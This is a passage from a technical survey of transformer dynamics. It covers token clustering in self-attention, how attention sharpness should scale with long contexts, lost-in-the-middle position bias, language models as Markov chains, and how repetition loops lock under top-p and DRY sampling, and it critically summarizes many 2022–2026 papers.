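A correlation between exponents and accuracy does not show that one causes the other, but the study also tested two training penalties. Accuracy on Sudoku fell when a penalty pushed multi-head models toward the symmetric form, which makes the mathematics tractable. It rose with a different penalty that kept the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1. The models had no causal mask, positional encoding or feed-forward blocks, so it is uncertain how far these results extend to ordinary language models.

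The same work explains how normalization stops rotating tokens from growing in length. Suppose a layer adds ηΩx to x, where the matrix Ω produces pure rotation at speed ω. In continuous time, the token would circle at a constant distance from the origin, but each discrete step multiplies that distance by √(1 + η²ω²), so the token spirals outward. Dividing by the new length removes this growth and leaves the rotation. In the Sudoku experiments, only models with normalization reached high accuracy.

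### Clusters that never merge in a large enough system

Full agreement can also lose its importance even when the matrices remain the identity. In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) let the number of tokens N and the number of components d grow together. Their vectors have length √d, and attention divides each inner product by √d, as a standard layer does. This is equivalent to using unit vectors with a sharpness of β√d, which is 32 when β = 1 and d = 1,024.

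For each cluster, Gao and colleagues define an overlap gap Δ, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle to the nearest other cluster. The estimate that gives separated groups an exponentially long lifetime also limits the share of attention that leaves a cluster to at most about N·exp(−β√d·Δ). If Δ stays above zero, this share vanishes in the limit, and every such arrangement is a stable fixed point. With finite N, the clusters drift together after a time that scales like exp(β√N·Δ)/N, and simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens agreed with this scaling.

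The theorem on full agreement still holds, because it keeps N fixed while time goes to infinity. If N goes to infinity first, the clusters last forever. In a real network, N and time are both finite, so the clusters are at best metastable.

Gao and colleagues also simulated random starts, and their results are a better guide to how many groups form in high dimensions than the estimates for tokens on a circle. At low β, nearly all tokens merge. At intermediate β, one large cluster coexists with many small ones, and at high β only small clusters remain, in numbers proportional to N. If random disturbances of relative size ε are applied to the tokens in a merged cluster, the cluster recovers when βε² is small and splits into many fragments when βε² is large.

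Two features of the model limit how well it applies to real transformers. Its tokens do not attend to themselves, and d is the dimension of the whole token vector. In a real layer, sharpness depends on the size of the queries and keys, which usually have only 64 or 128 components however wide the transformer is.

### Vector length and positional encoding

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed across depth and drops normalization, but allows a wider range of matrices. Its theorems depend on the matrix A = QᵀK·V⁻¹. If A is symmetric and positive definite, the distances between tokens never shrink. If A is negative definite, the distances never grow, and if QᵀK is also positive definite, all tokens shrink to zero. In simulations with other matrices, tokens usually diverged to infinity.

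The symmetry condition V = QᵀK makes A the identity, so the distances between tokens never shrink. On the sphere, however, attention with identity weights brings tokens together. These results are compatible because the angle between two tokens can shrink even when the distance between them doesn't. For example, the vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11) are as far apart as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the angle between them is about 5 degrees instead of 90. In simulations by Pham and colleagues, tokens that diverged to infinity often formed a few groups, each with a common direction.

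Positional encoding represents where each token is in the text. Absolute encoding adds a fixed vector pᵢ to the token at position i. Treating xᵢ + pᵢ as the token recovers the original equation, so this encoding hardly changes the dynamics. Tokens that would have shrunk to zero approach −pᵢ instead. Rotary encoding makes the query–key matrix depend on how far apart two tokens are in the text. Pham and colleagues show in simulation that this change can turn a system whose tokens shrink into one whose tokens grow. In a trained model without normalization or feed-forward blocks, the lengths of token vectors and the distances between them also grew faster across the layers with rotary encoding than with absolute encoding.

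To see whether this matters for performance, they trained models with absolute encoding and forced the attention weights into each regime:

| Constraint on attention weights | Test perplexity on WikiText-103 | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 71.80 |
| Tokens shrink | 33.05 | 71.34 |
| Mixed | 32.78 | 71.60 |
| Tokens grow | 32.07 | 71.96 |

The ranking is the same on both tasks, but the best and worst constraints differ by only about 3 percent in perplexity. A small change to rotary encoding that favors growth lowered perplexity from 32.35 to 32.04. Pham and colleagues use "convergence" for vectors that shrink to zero, and tokens in their better-performing regime form groups with common directions, so these results don't show that clustering harms a model.

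### Clusters and plateaus in trained networks

ALBERT is a natural model for testing the theory because its layers share weights. Geshkovski and colleagues plotted histograms of the inner products between all pairs of normalized token vectors in ALBERT XLarge. A peak near 1 grew from layer to layer, as it would if the tokens were clustering.

*Part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same method to seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base, ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge. The core prompts are English prose passages about 23 to 489 tokens long. The main measure is the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

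The share of pairs this similar rose with depth in every model. It reached nearly 100 percent in ALBERT-base, and 87 to 97 percent in the smallest GPT-2 on long prompts. In ALBERT-xlarge it stayed below about 30 percent, even after 48 passes through the shared layer, so that model was far from full agreement. This seems at odds with the published histogram for ALBERT-xlarge, a standard illustration of clustering, but both results can be right because the prompts were different and a peak can grow visibly while most pairs remain outside it.

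The post also reports plateaus, runs of layers in which the clusters hardly change, but the evidence for these is weaker. The main rule counts any three consecutive layers as a plateau if the share of similar pairs varies by less than 10 percent of its average. This would include layers before any clustering, where the share stays at zero, and layers after a complete collapse. Tracking individual clusters is more informative. In ALBERT-base, a Wikipedia paragraph produced about 287 clusters over 48 passes, with 57 mergers. Clusters lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most. An average of five layers is not clearly long enough to call them metastable. *Part 1* withdrew its first comparison of how long clusters last with how fast they form because that comparison mixed data from different prompts.

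### Falling energy and the effect of dimension

*Part 1* reports that two predictions failed. The first was that the interaction energy rises at every layer. The energy rose over the network as a whole, but in every model and on every prompt it fell at one or more layers. The post suggests this may happen because value matrices with negative eigenvalues push some tokens apart.

The drop in energy shows that these networks don't follow the flow for identity weights, but attention could still follow some other energy. If the weights satisfied the symmetry condition, the quantity that rises would contain the matrix P = QᵀK, which the post's energy omits. Feed-forward blocks also act between measurements, and they can separate tokens on their own.

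The second was that tokens merge faster in higher dimensions. ALBERT-base, with 768 components, collapsed within about 24 passes, while ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048, had not collapsed after 48. But the theory probably does not predict faster merging in higher dimensions. The exact equation for tokens at equal angles contains the number of tokens and β but not the dimension, and the same is true of the guaranteed rate for tokens in one hemisphere. The two models also have different trained weights, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

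*Part 1* proposes that the value matrix's largest eigenvalue by magnitude determines the speed of collapse, but its argument has gaps. It associates smaller eigenvalues with slower collapse, yet places BERT-base, whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of only 0.94, among the fast models. It also estimates that ALBERT-xlarge would need about 75 passes to collapse, but its formula for the number of passes gives −0.43.

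Many of the post's numbers have yet to be recomputed with corrected code, including the comparison with an untrained ALBERT. That comparison is needed to tell whether clustering is learned, because attention with random weights can also bring tokens together. According to the introduction, the untrained model did not cluster, but the conclusion lists this result as still to come. All seven models date from 2018 or 2019, and the largest has about 1.5 billion parameters.

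### A direction shared by all tokens

High cosine similarity can arise without any clustering. Suppose that every token vector is the sum of a common part c and an individual part rᵢ, and that the individual parts all have length r and are perpendicular to c and to one another. The cosine between any two tokens is then

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + r²)

If the token vectors share a common part three times as long as their individual parts, every pair has a cosine of 0.9, even when the individual parts are orthogonal. A feed-forward block can produce a common part without any attraction between tokens, by adding the same bias vector to each one. If successive layers add similar vectors, the cosines rise with depth, and a histogram of them would show a growing peak near 1, just as it would if attention were pulling the tokens together.

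Subtracting the average vector before computing the cosines fixes this. In this example the cosines then drop to about zero, whereas several separate clusters would remain visible. *Part 1* subtracts the average when it compares the geometry of neighboring layers, and explains that a large shared component would otherwise inflate the similarity. It does not subtract the average when it computes the share of pairs with cosines above 0.9, which is its main evidence that clusters form.

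The post also measures effective rank, roughly the number of directions the vectors occupy, which helps in the extreme cases. For 450 tokens with a common part three times as long as the individual ones, the post's formula gives about 306, although every pair has a cosine of 0.9. ALBERT-base fell to about 1.4, so a shared direction of moderate strength cannot explain its collapse. The smallest GPT-2's figure of about 1.6 is harder to interpret, because the post calculates effective rank before rescaling the vectors, and a few very long vectors can also make it small. ALBERT-xlarge stayed above 55, which leaves both clusters and a shared direction possible.

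### Prompts on the same topic

Research on newer models has instead tested whether separate prompts on the same topic end up close together. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds. At layer 24 of 32, the prompts formed four distinct groups, even though they shared almost no keywords. Questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, for example, were close together. Programming languages formed the clearest groups at layer 19, and natural languages at layer 27. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma models behaved similarly.

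Chytas and Singh explain this by treating the layers as a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together. They look for a matrix M and a vector t such that repeating the step

h → Mh + t

carries the vectors at layer 0 to those at the later layer. If M is a contraction, endless repetition leads every starting point to a single fixed point, which they call the concept's attractor.

The fit is weak evidence that the network works this way. Llama's vectors have 4,096 components, so M has about 17 million entries. A map this flexible can match a modest number of prompts even if the real layers do something else. The real layers also differ from one another. The groups are clearest at one depth, but the remaining layers keep moving the vectors, whereas an attractor in the dynamical-systems sense would hold them there. In most of the paper's applications, the "attractor" is the average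 vector of the prompts on a topic.

That average is useful in its own right. When Chytas and Singh converted the averages into words, the one for Harry Potter yielded "Hogwarts" and the pound sign, which did not appear in the prompts. They also used averages to block questions about particular authors in TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget selected information. In the hardest version, the model's overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 19.54 on a 100-point scale, while its score for general usefulness fell only from 62.67 to 61.34. The filter compares a new vector with a stored average, so it needs topics to occupy separate regions at one layer. It would work equally well if no layer were a contraction.

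## What the layer equations predict for long inputs

Each new token depends on the whole conversation so far, so the input to the layers grows with the conversation. The layer equations include the number of tokens, n, in the sum that normalizes the attention weights, so they predict how attention changes as n grows.

### Attention flattens as the text grows

Suppose that one token matches a query with a score of 1 and all the others match it with a score of 0. The matching token then gets the weight

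exp(β) / (exp(β) + n − 1)

At β = 5, the matching token's weight is 0.60 in a text of 100 tokens, 0.13 in 1,000 and 0.015 in 10,000. It falls because the small contributions of the other tokens add up, even though the match is equally good. More generally, if all scores lie between −1 and 1, no weight can exceed exp(2β)/n, so at fixed β every weight falls toward zero as the text grows.

When attention is flat, all tokens receive nearly the same average, so they become alike. Rigollet points out that this speeds up clustering. To keep the matching token's weight at one half, exp(β) must equal n − 1, so β must grow like log n.

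### A threshold for β = γ log n

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, turned this into a theorem for the equal-angle model, in which every pair of tokens has the same inner product ρ. If β = γ log n, a token's own term in the softmax sum is n^γ, and the terms of all the others add up to about n^(1+γρ). The two are equal at

γ = 1/(1 − ρ)

For attention without a residual connection, the similarity of any two outputs after one layer has these limits as n goes to infinity:

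- Below the threshold it is 1, because every token receives the same average.
- At the threshold it is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ).
- Above the threshold it is still ρ, because each token attends only to itself.

The middle value follows from the two terms being equal, which makes each output half the token itself and half the average of all tokens. Each output has squared length (1 + 3ρ)/4, and two different outputs have inner product ρ, so their similarity is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2 and the similarity at that threshold is 0.8.

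The jump is sharp only in the limit. With 10,000 tokens and ρ = 0.5, the formula for the weights gives:

| γ | β | Weight on itself | Weight on each other token | Similarity after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.9999 |
| 1.5 | 13.8 | 0.09 | 0.000091 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.50 | 0.000050 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 23.0 | 0.91 | 0.000009 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |

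With 10,000 tokens, a token's weight on itself rises gradually from 9 to 91 percent as γ increases from 1.5 to 2.5. With a million tokens, the same rise still spans γ = 1.67 to 2.33. In a model with fixed β, changing the length of the text moves attention across the threshold. If β = 18.4, the critical value for 10,000 tokens, then at 100,000 tokens the weight on itself falls to 9 percent and the similarity after one layer rises to 0.99.

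A residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the original token, weakens the collapse. If the original token has length 1, the three limits for ρ = 0.5 become 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. But the threshold rises as tokens become more similar. A critical layer without a residual connection raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the next layer's threshold to 5, so at γ = 2 that next layer averages the tokens almost uniformly. In this model, critical scaling with a constant γ therefore delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

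Equal angles also mean that no token is closer to some tokens than to others, so Chen and colleagues let the inner products vary between ρ₁ and ρ₂. Attention still draws tokens together below 1/(1 − ρ₁) and leaves them in place above 1/(1 − ρ₂). Under a further assumption about how the inner products are grouped, they prove that there is a range in between where each token attends to a small set of close matches, which is what a useful model needs. They tested the predictions on random vectors passed through one attention layer, not on a trained model.

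### How fast sharpness has to grow

The log n law assumes that the gap between the best score and the others stays the same as the text grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions, so a longer text contains more near-matches. About n·β^(−(d−1)/2) tokens are close enough to the query to take a significant share of its attention. Setting this number to 1 gives a critical sharpness β of order n^(2/(d−1)). With d = 3, sharpness has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With d = 64, a text 100 times as long needs about 16 percent more sharpness, whereas the log n law requires 50 percent more when the text grows from 10,000 to a million tokens.

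Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain such differences with one quantity. For a given query, let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the best one, including the best one itself. The critical sharpness is then of the order of

Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0

If β is far below Λ, the best match does not stand out from the runner-up, and if β is far above it, one token receives all the attention. In the equal-angle model, N jumps from 1 to n at t = 1 − ρ, so Λ = log n/(1 − ρ), the same threshold as before.

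Real models do not all follow the log n law. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens and made β grow as a power of log n. The model predicted text best when that power was between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a small GPT model that learned a separate β for each position up to 1,024. The best-fitting power for that model was 0.4 to 0.5.

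### Scaling in deployed models

Several model developers sharpen attention on long inputs. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes "LogN-Scaling", which multiplies attention scores by a factor that depends on the ratio of the text's length to the training length. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) uses the attention scaling from *YaRN* (2023), a method for extending a model's context. YaRN usually multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln s, where s is the factor by which the context grows. At s = 4 this makes the scores 30 percent larger. Olmo 3, an open model, had YaRN built in during pre-training, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026).

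Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested directly whether flattening causes failures. They trained 345-million-parameter models on texts of about 8,000 tokens (8K) and asked them to retrieve facts from longer ones. In a model with ordinary full attention, the average entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 nats at 8K to 7.07 at 64K. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 85 tokens at 8K and about 1,180 at 64K, a 14-fold increase for a text eight times as long. Accuracy at retrieving a single fact fell from 100 percent to 1 percent. They then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of position and reaches only 1.21 at 64K. This halved the rise in entropy and restored retrieval accuracy to 100 percent. On a harder task, following a chain of variable assignments, accuracy at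 64K rose only from 0 to 21 percent.

In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), sharpening attention by a fixed factor of 1.5 improved retrieval at long lengths, but a factor that grew logarithmically with position improved it more. In *SWAN-GPT* (2025), logarithmic scaling raised the 8K-token retrieval score of a model trained on 1K-token texts from 0.171 to 0.957. Sharpening does not always help, however. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model did better on 512K-token prompts without YaRN's extra sharpening.

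Long inputs also cause failures that have little to do with flattening and that the particle equations don't describe. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, HiLS and NSA, that select a fixed number of text blocks for each query. Entropy barely changed in either, yet at 128K HiLS found a single fact every time and NSA only 9 percent of the time. By 64K, NSA rarely ranked the block with the needed fact first. With standard rotary position encoding, the accuracy of full attention fell from 100 percent at 8K to zero at 16K, probably because some rotations reached angles that did not occur in training.

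All these models were tested on texts longer than the ones they had trained on. Training on long texts can enlarge a model's queries and keys, which sharpens its attention, so flattening predicts behavior better beyond the training length than within it.

### The causal mask makes influence one-way

The clustering theorems leave out the causal mask. With the mask, the sum in the self-attention flow for token i runs only over tokens 1 to i. The first token attends only to itself and, with identity weights, never moves. The second moves only in response to the first, the third responds to the first two, and no token affects an earlier one. Because the influence between tokens is no longer mutual, the proof that attention increases an energy function no longer applies.

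Attention carries influence only from earlier tokens to later ones, which favors early tokens. If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the token at position i gives each of them a weight of 1/i. In a text of n tokens, the token at position k therefore receives a total weight of about ln(n/k) from later tokens. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is 6.9 for the tenth token and 0.69 for the middle one. More layers strengthen the effect because an early token also affects later tokens through the ones it has already influenced.

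### Why the middle may have less influence

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Claude and other models questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the relevant one. Accuracy was high when the relevant document came first or last and lower in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Several theories derive a U-shape like this from the causal mask combined with a bias toward recent tokens.

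Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, looks at networks before training, when attention is nearly flat. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text. After H layers without residual connections, its influence on the last token has the density

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

which is largest at the beginning. If each layer keeps a share 1 − α of the old vector and takes α from attention, the last token also keeps a direct influence of (1 − α)^H on itself. With 24 layers this is 8 percent of all influence for α = 0.1, but only 0.000006 percent for α = 0.5, so the strength of the recent end depends heavily on α. Influence in this formula also keeps falling until just before the last token and then jumps, so the least influential tokens are near the end, not in the middle.

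In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the measured gradients had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's predictions, and rotary encoding made almost no difference. In the trained version, the gradients kept a U-shape, but the peak at the end spread over more tokens and extra spikes appeared where one document followed another. The gradients measure how much a small change at each position would alter the last vector, and Chowdhury does not claim that they measure retrieval accuracy.

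In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also include positional encoding. They find that its effect competes with those of the mask and the residual connections, often producing a U-shaped profile. According to Chowdhury, their predicted profiles had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 with those of pretrained models, but the calculation uses residual strengths measured in those same models.

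Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, return to tokens on a circle. Each token responds only to earlier ones, and a factor exp(−λ(j − k)/n) weakens the pull of token k on token j as the distance between them grows. The tokens start at independent random angles. The paper measures retrieval by how closely the last token's final angle matches the starting angle of a chosen source token.

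In the limit of infinitely many tokens, the position of the source makes no difference, because no single token matters. The U-shape appears in the next correction, which is of order 1/n. For tokens that start close together, the influence of a source at fraction σ of the text is proportional to

exp(λσ)·(c + c²Y/2 + c³Y²/12 + …), where Y = ln((exp(λ) − 1)/(exp(λσ) − 1))

Here c = β·exp(β)·t, and t is depth time. The first term is the direct pull, which is strongest for recent sources. The others come from paths through intermediate tokens, and these favor early sources. For β = λ = 1, the formula gives the following influence relative to the weakest position:

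| Position of the source | Depth time 0.11 | Depth time 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way through | 1.24 | 2.74 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| End | 1.67 | 1.05 |

The weakest position moves from near the beginning to past the middle as depth increases. For these values of β and λ, the proof that there is only one minimum covers less than half a unit of depth time. Duerinckx and colleagues also simulated a higher-dimensional version with random matrices close to the identity and again found a U-shape, but they did not compare the theory with trained models. The theory also doesn't cover rotary encoding, which many current models use.

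A more general analysis suggests that the U-shape is not inevitable. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) allow trained weights and feed-forward blocks, and trace the gradient of the loss backward through the layers to each input position. They split this gradient into a part that passes through residual connections, a part that passes through attention to earlier tokens, and a local part. The mask can amplify early positions. Residual connections can preserve a bias toward recent positions but do not create it. A U-shape follows only if the parts satisfy certain inequalities, which depend on the weights, the data and the task. Chowdhury's stronger result holds because random weights make attention nearly uniform. Huan and Yuan's experiments are controlled simulations, in which a method that evened out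 one measure of influence did not always reduce the neglect of the middle.

None of this work establishes how strongly current frontier models underuse the middle of long inputs. The accuracy results that prompted it come from 2023 models, and gradients from a model with half a billion parameters are a poor substitute for accuracy results from current models.

### Weaker access to old text, but no preferred topic

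Flattening may make it harder for a model to single out an old detail in a long conversation. Under completely flat attention, a 200-token instruction receives 10 percent of the weight in a 2,000-token conversation and 0.1 percent in a 200,000-token one. The causal mask favors an instruction at the very beginning, so the equations do not settle whether opening instructions lose influence faster than later remarks. That depends on the trained weights and the positional encoding.

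The equations are even less useful for predicting which topic, persona or habit a conversation will move toward. With identity weights, rotating all the input vectors rotates every later vector in the same way. No direction is special, so if one direction stood for poetry and another for tax law, the equations would not bias the tokens toward either. Any such bias has to come from the trained weights or the text. A model that loses track of an instruction may stop following it, and tests of drift can measure this, but the equations do not predict what the model will do instead.

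## Generated text as a trajectory through states

The state of a dynamical system has to include everything its future depends on. For a language model with fixed weights, the state is the full context, meaning the prompt and every token generated so far.

A single hidden vector is usually not enough to define the state. The last-layer vector at the newest position determines the probabilities for the next token, but not for the one after it, because the next pass also attends to all earlier positions. If one prompt asks for a poem and another for a recipe, and both ask for an answer that begins with "Certainly", the probabilities for the first token may be nearly identical, but the two texts soon diverge. Jaca and colleagues define the state as a whole window of hidden vectors, but their trajectories follow only the newest one, so a trajectory can return to an earlier point without the text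 repeating itself.

Most software for running transformers stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache normally adds no information beyond the text, because a fresh run on the same text produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding. But if the software drops the oldest tokens and keeps the cached vectors of the others, those vectors can carry information about the dropped text, because the network computed them while that text was still in the window.

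### A fixed window without randomness

Let V now be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the number in the window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. With greedy decoding, each of the V^K possible windows has exactly one successor, so the text must return to an earlier window within V^K steps and then repeat forever.

With V = 2 and K = 3 there are eight windows. If the next digit is always the more common one in the window, 001 leads to 010, then 100, then 000, where it stays. Both 000 and 111 are attractors under this rule, each with a basin of four windows. If the next digit is instead 1 when the sum of the window is odd and 0 when it is even, 000 and 111 are still fixed points, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four windows form the cycle 001, 011, 110, 100. Every window is already on a cycle under this second rule, so the text always ends in a cycle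 even though there are no attractors.

The guarantee doesn't matter in practice for a real model. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and a window of K = 2,048 tokens, which gives about 10^9,628 possible windows. A computer writing a million tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^24 tokens. Most of the possible windows are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones as roughly V·b^(K−1), where b is the number of plausible continuations at each step. Even with b = 2, that is about 10^621.

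Real models start repeating themselves far sooner. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, prompted Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with the beginnings of 16,000 sentences and used greedy decoding. In 82 percent of cases, the model produced a phrase and then repeated it at least twice. If each window had a randomly chosen successor, the first return to an earlier window would take around 10^4,814 steps. The loops must therefore come from what the model has learned, not from the finite number of windows.

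### Random sampling and the stationary distribution

Softmax gives every token a positive probability. If the software samples from all of them, the model can get from any full window to any other within K steps by generating the target's tokens in order. The sequence of windows is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next window depend only on the current one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is not true of the newest token alone.

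*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that this chain has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over windows that stays the same after another step. The chain converges to this distribution from every prompt, so with full random sampling and a fixed window, there are no permanent traps and the prompt makes no difference in the long run.

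How long this takes depends on the sampling temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with V = 2 and K = 3 on 40 digits. At a temperature of 2 it converged in about 30 steps, and at 1 in about 300. At 0.2 it had not converged after a million. They also prove that after n steps, the probability of any window differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Since there are V^K destinations and their probabilities add up to one, ε cannot exceed V^(−K). For a model the size of GPT-3, the bound therefore takes at least about 10^9,631 tokens to fall by half. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem does not show that it is. When Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound for full-size models, they set ε to 10^(−6), which is impossibly large for a chain with that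 many windows.

In this setting, "attractor" can only mean a region where the text stays for a long time. If the chance of leaving is 1 percent per token, the average stay is 100 tokens, and 5 percent of stays last more than 300. If the chance is one in a million, the average stay is a million tokens, and few experiments run long enough to distinguish the region from a permanent trap.

Two features of deployed models change these conclusions. Models can produce an end-of-text symbol, which *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) treats as an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves. If there is some chance of stopping from every window, the only stationary distribution puts all its weight on this state. Many programs also set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling, which makes permanent traps possible again.

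### A context that keeps growing

Until a chatbot's conversation reaches the context limit, each state is longer than the one before, so no state recurs and there are no fixed points or cycles. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) write in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* that attractors in large language models are "generally neither well-defined nor directly observable", and they refer to metastable regions instead.

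Attractors can still exist in a summary of the state, such as the topic, the latest sentence or an embedding of the last paragraph. If the summary is the latest sentence, a text that repeats one sentence forever is at a fixed point. But a summary leaves out information, so the chance that the text leaves such a state can depend on how long it has been there.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, work this out for loops. Let Qₙ be the probability that a text with n copies of a passage goes on to complete another. The probability of at least m more copies is then

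Qₙ · Qₙ₊₁ · … · Qₙ₊ₘ₋₁

Under full random sampling, a loop can end at any step, but it has a positive probability of lasting forever if the escape probabilities 1 − Qₙ have a finite sum. For example, if the escape probability after n copies is 1/n², half of all loops that reach two copies never end, whereas if it is 1/n, every loop eventually ends. With a fixed window, the escape probability stops falling once copies fill the window, so every loop eventually ends.

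### How repetition feeds itself

Whether real loops persist depends on how Qₙ changes as copies accumulate. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times. After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more likely than the first time. The average probability rose with further copies until it levelled off. Even the probability of random token strings rose, though that of initially likely sentences rose faster and higher. In Wikipedia articles, by contrast, only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that probability increased significantly after ten copies in every large model it tested, and showed that one repeated token is enough to start the effect.

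Induction heads, a type of attention head, are part of the explanation. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences and raises the probability of whatever followed them. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e", the last e matches the earlier e, which was followed by c, so the head raises the probability of c. This helps the model copy a name from earlier in a document, but in a loop every copy adds another match.

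Researchers have also found "repetition neurons" in feed-forward blocks. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), these neurons and induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not align strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) switched off parts of a model as a loop began. Switching off the top 3 percent of induction heads reduced repetition sharply, but switching off more brought some of it back, and switching off random heads also reduced it slightly. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers cut repetition by up to 40 percent.

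These results suggest more than one mechanism, and Mahaut and Franzon found direct evidence for this. They compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops they induced by putting the same passage in the prompt twice. The model generated identical text in both cases. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, while others mattered in only one. The model's confidence was high from the first copy in the spontaneous loops, but started low and grew in the induced ones.

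### When a loop becomes permanent

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9, and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of at least p, only that token is kept. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. A loop never ends if every position in it stays locked.

If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.99, sampling from the full distribution completes another copy with probability 0.90, so the loop lasts for about nine more copies on average. At 0.999 per token, it lasts for about 99. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, both loops are permanent as long as the probabilities do not fall. A lower temperature makes permanent loops more likely if the software applies it before discarding tokens. At T = 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.82 is already certain to be chosen.

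Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, 71 to 100 percent of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under full sampling.

Their analysis also predicts when a common remedy will fail. DRY, a sampling method popular among people who run models on their own computers, penalizes a token more the longer the repeated passage it would extend. To protect formatting, it does not count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. If the longest stretch of a loop without any of these has g tokens, the default penalty on the token's score cannot exceed

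0.8 · 1.75^(g−3), for g ≥ 3

With p = 0.9, a position is then certain to lock if the model gives the loop token a probability of at least 0.9985 for g = 6, or 0.9999998 for g = 8. Models often reach the lower threshold but seldom the higher one. In the experiments, 61 percent of passages with g = 6 stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 percent with g = 8. When the models generated text freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had g of 7 or less. Chen and Wang then added a penalty that grows with the number of copies, whatever punctuation they contain. In 1,800 generations of structured text, this reduced loops from 167 to 34, and loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero.

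These forecasts work because the future context inside a loop is known exactly, so one can calculate every probability in advance. They predict how long a loop will last once it starts, but not whether it will start.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so loops have more chances to form. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it was trained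 on, looped in 4 percent. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so imperfect learning must be part of the cause.

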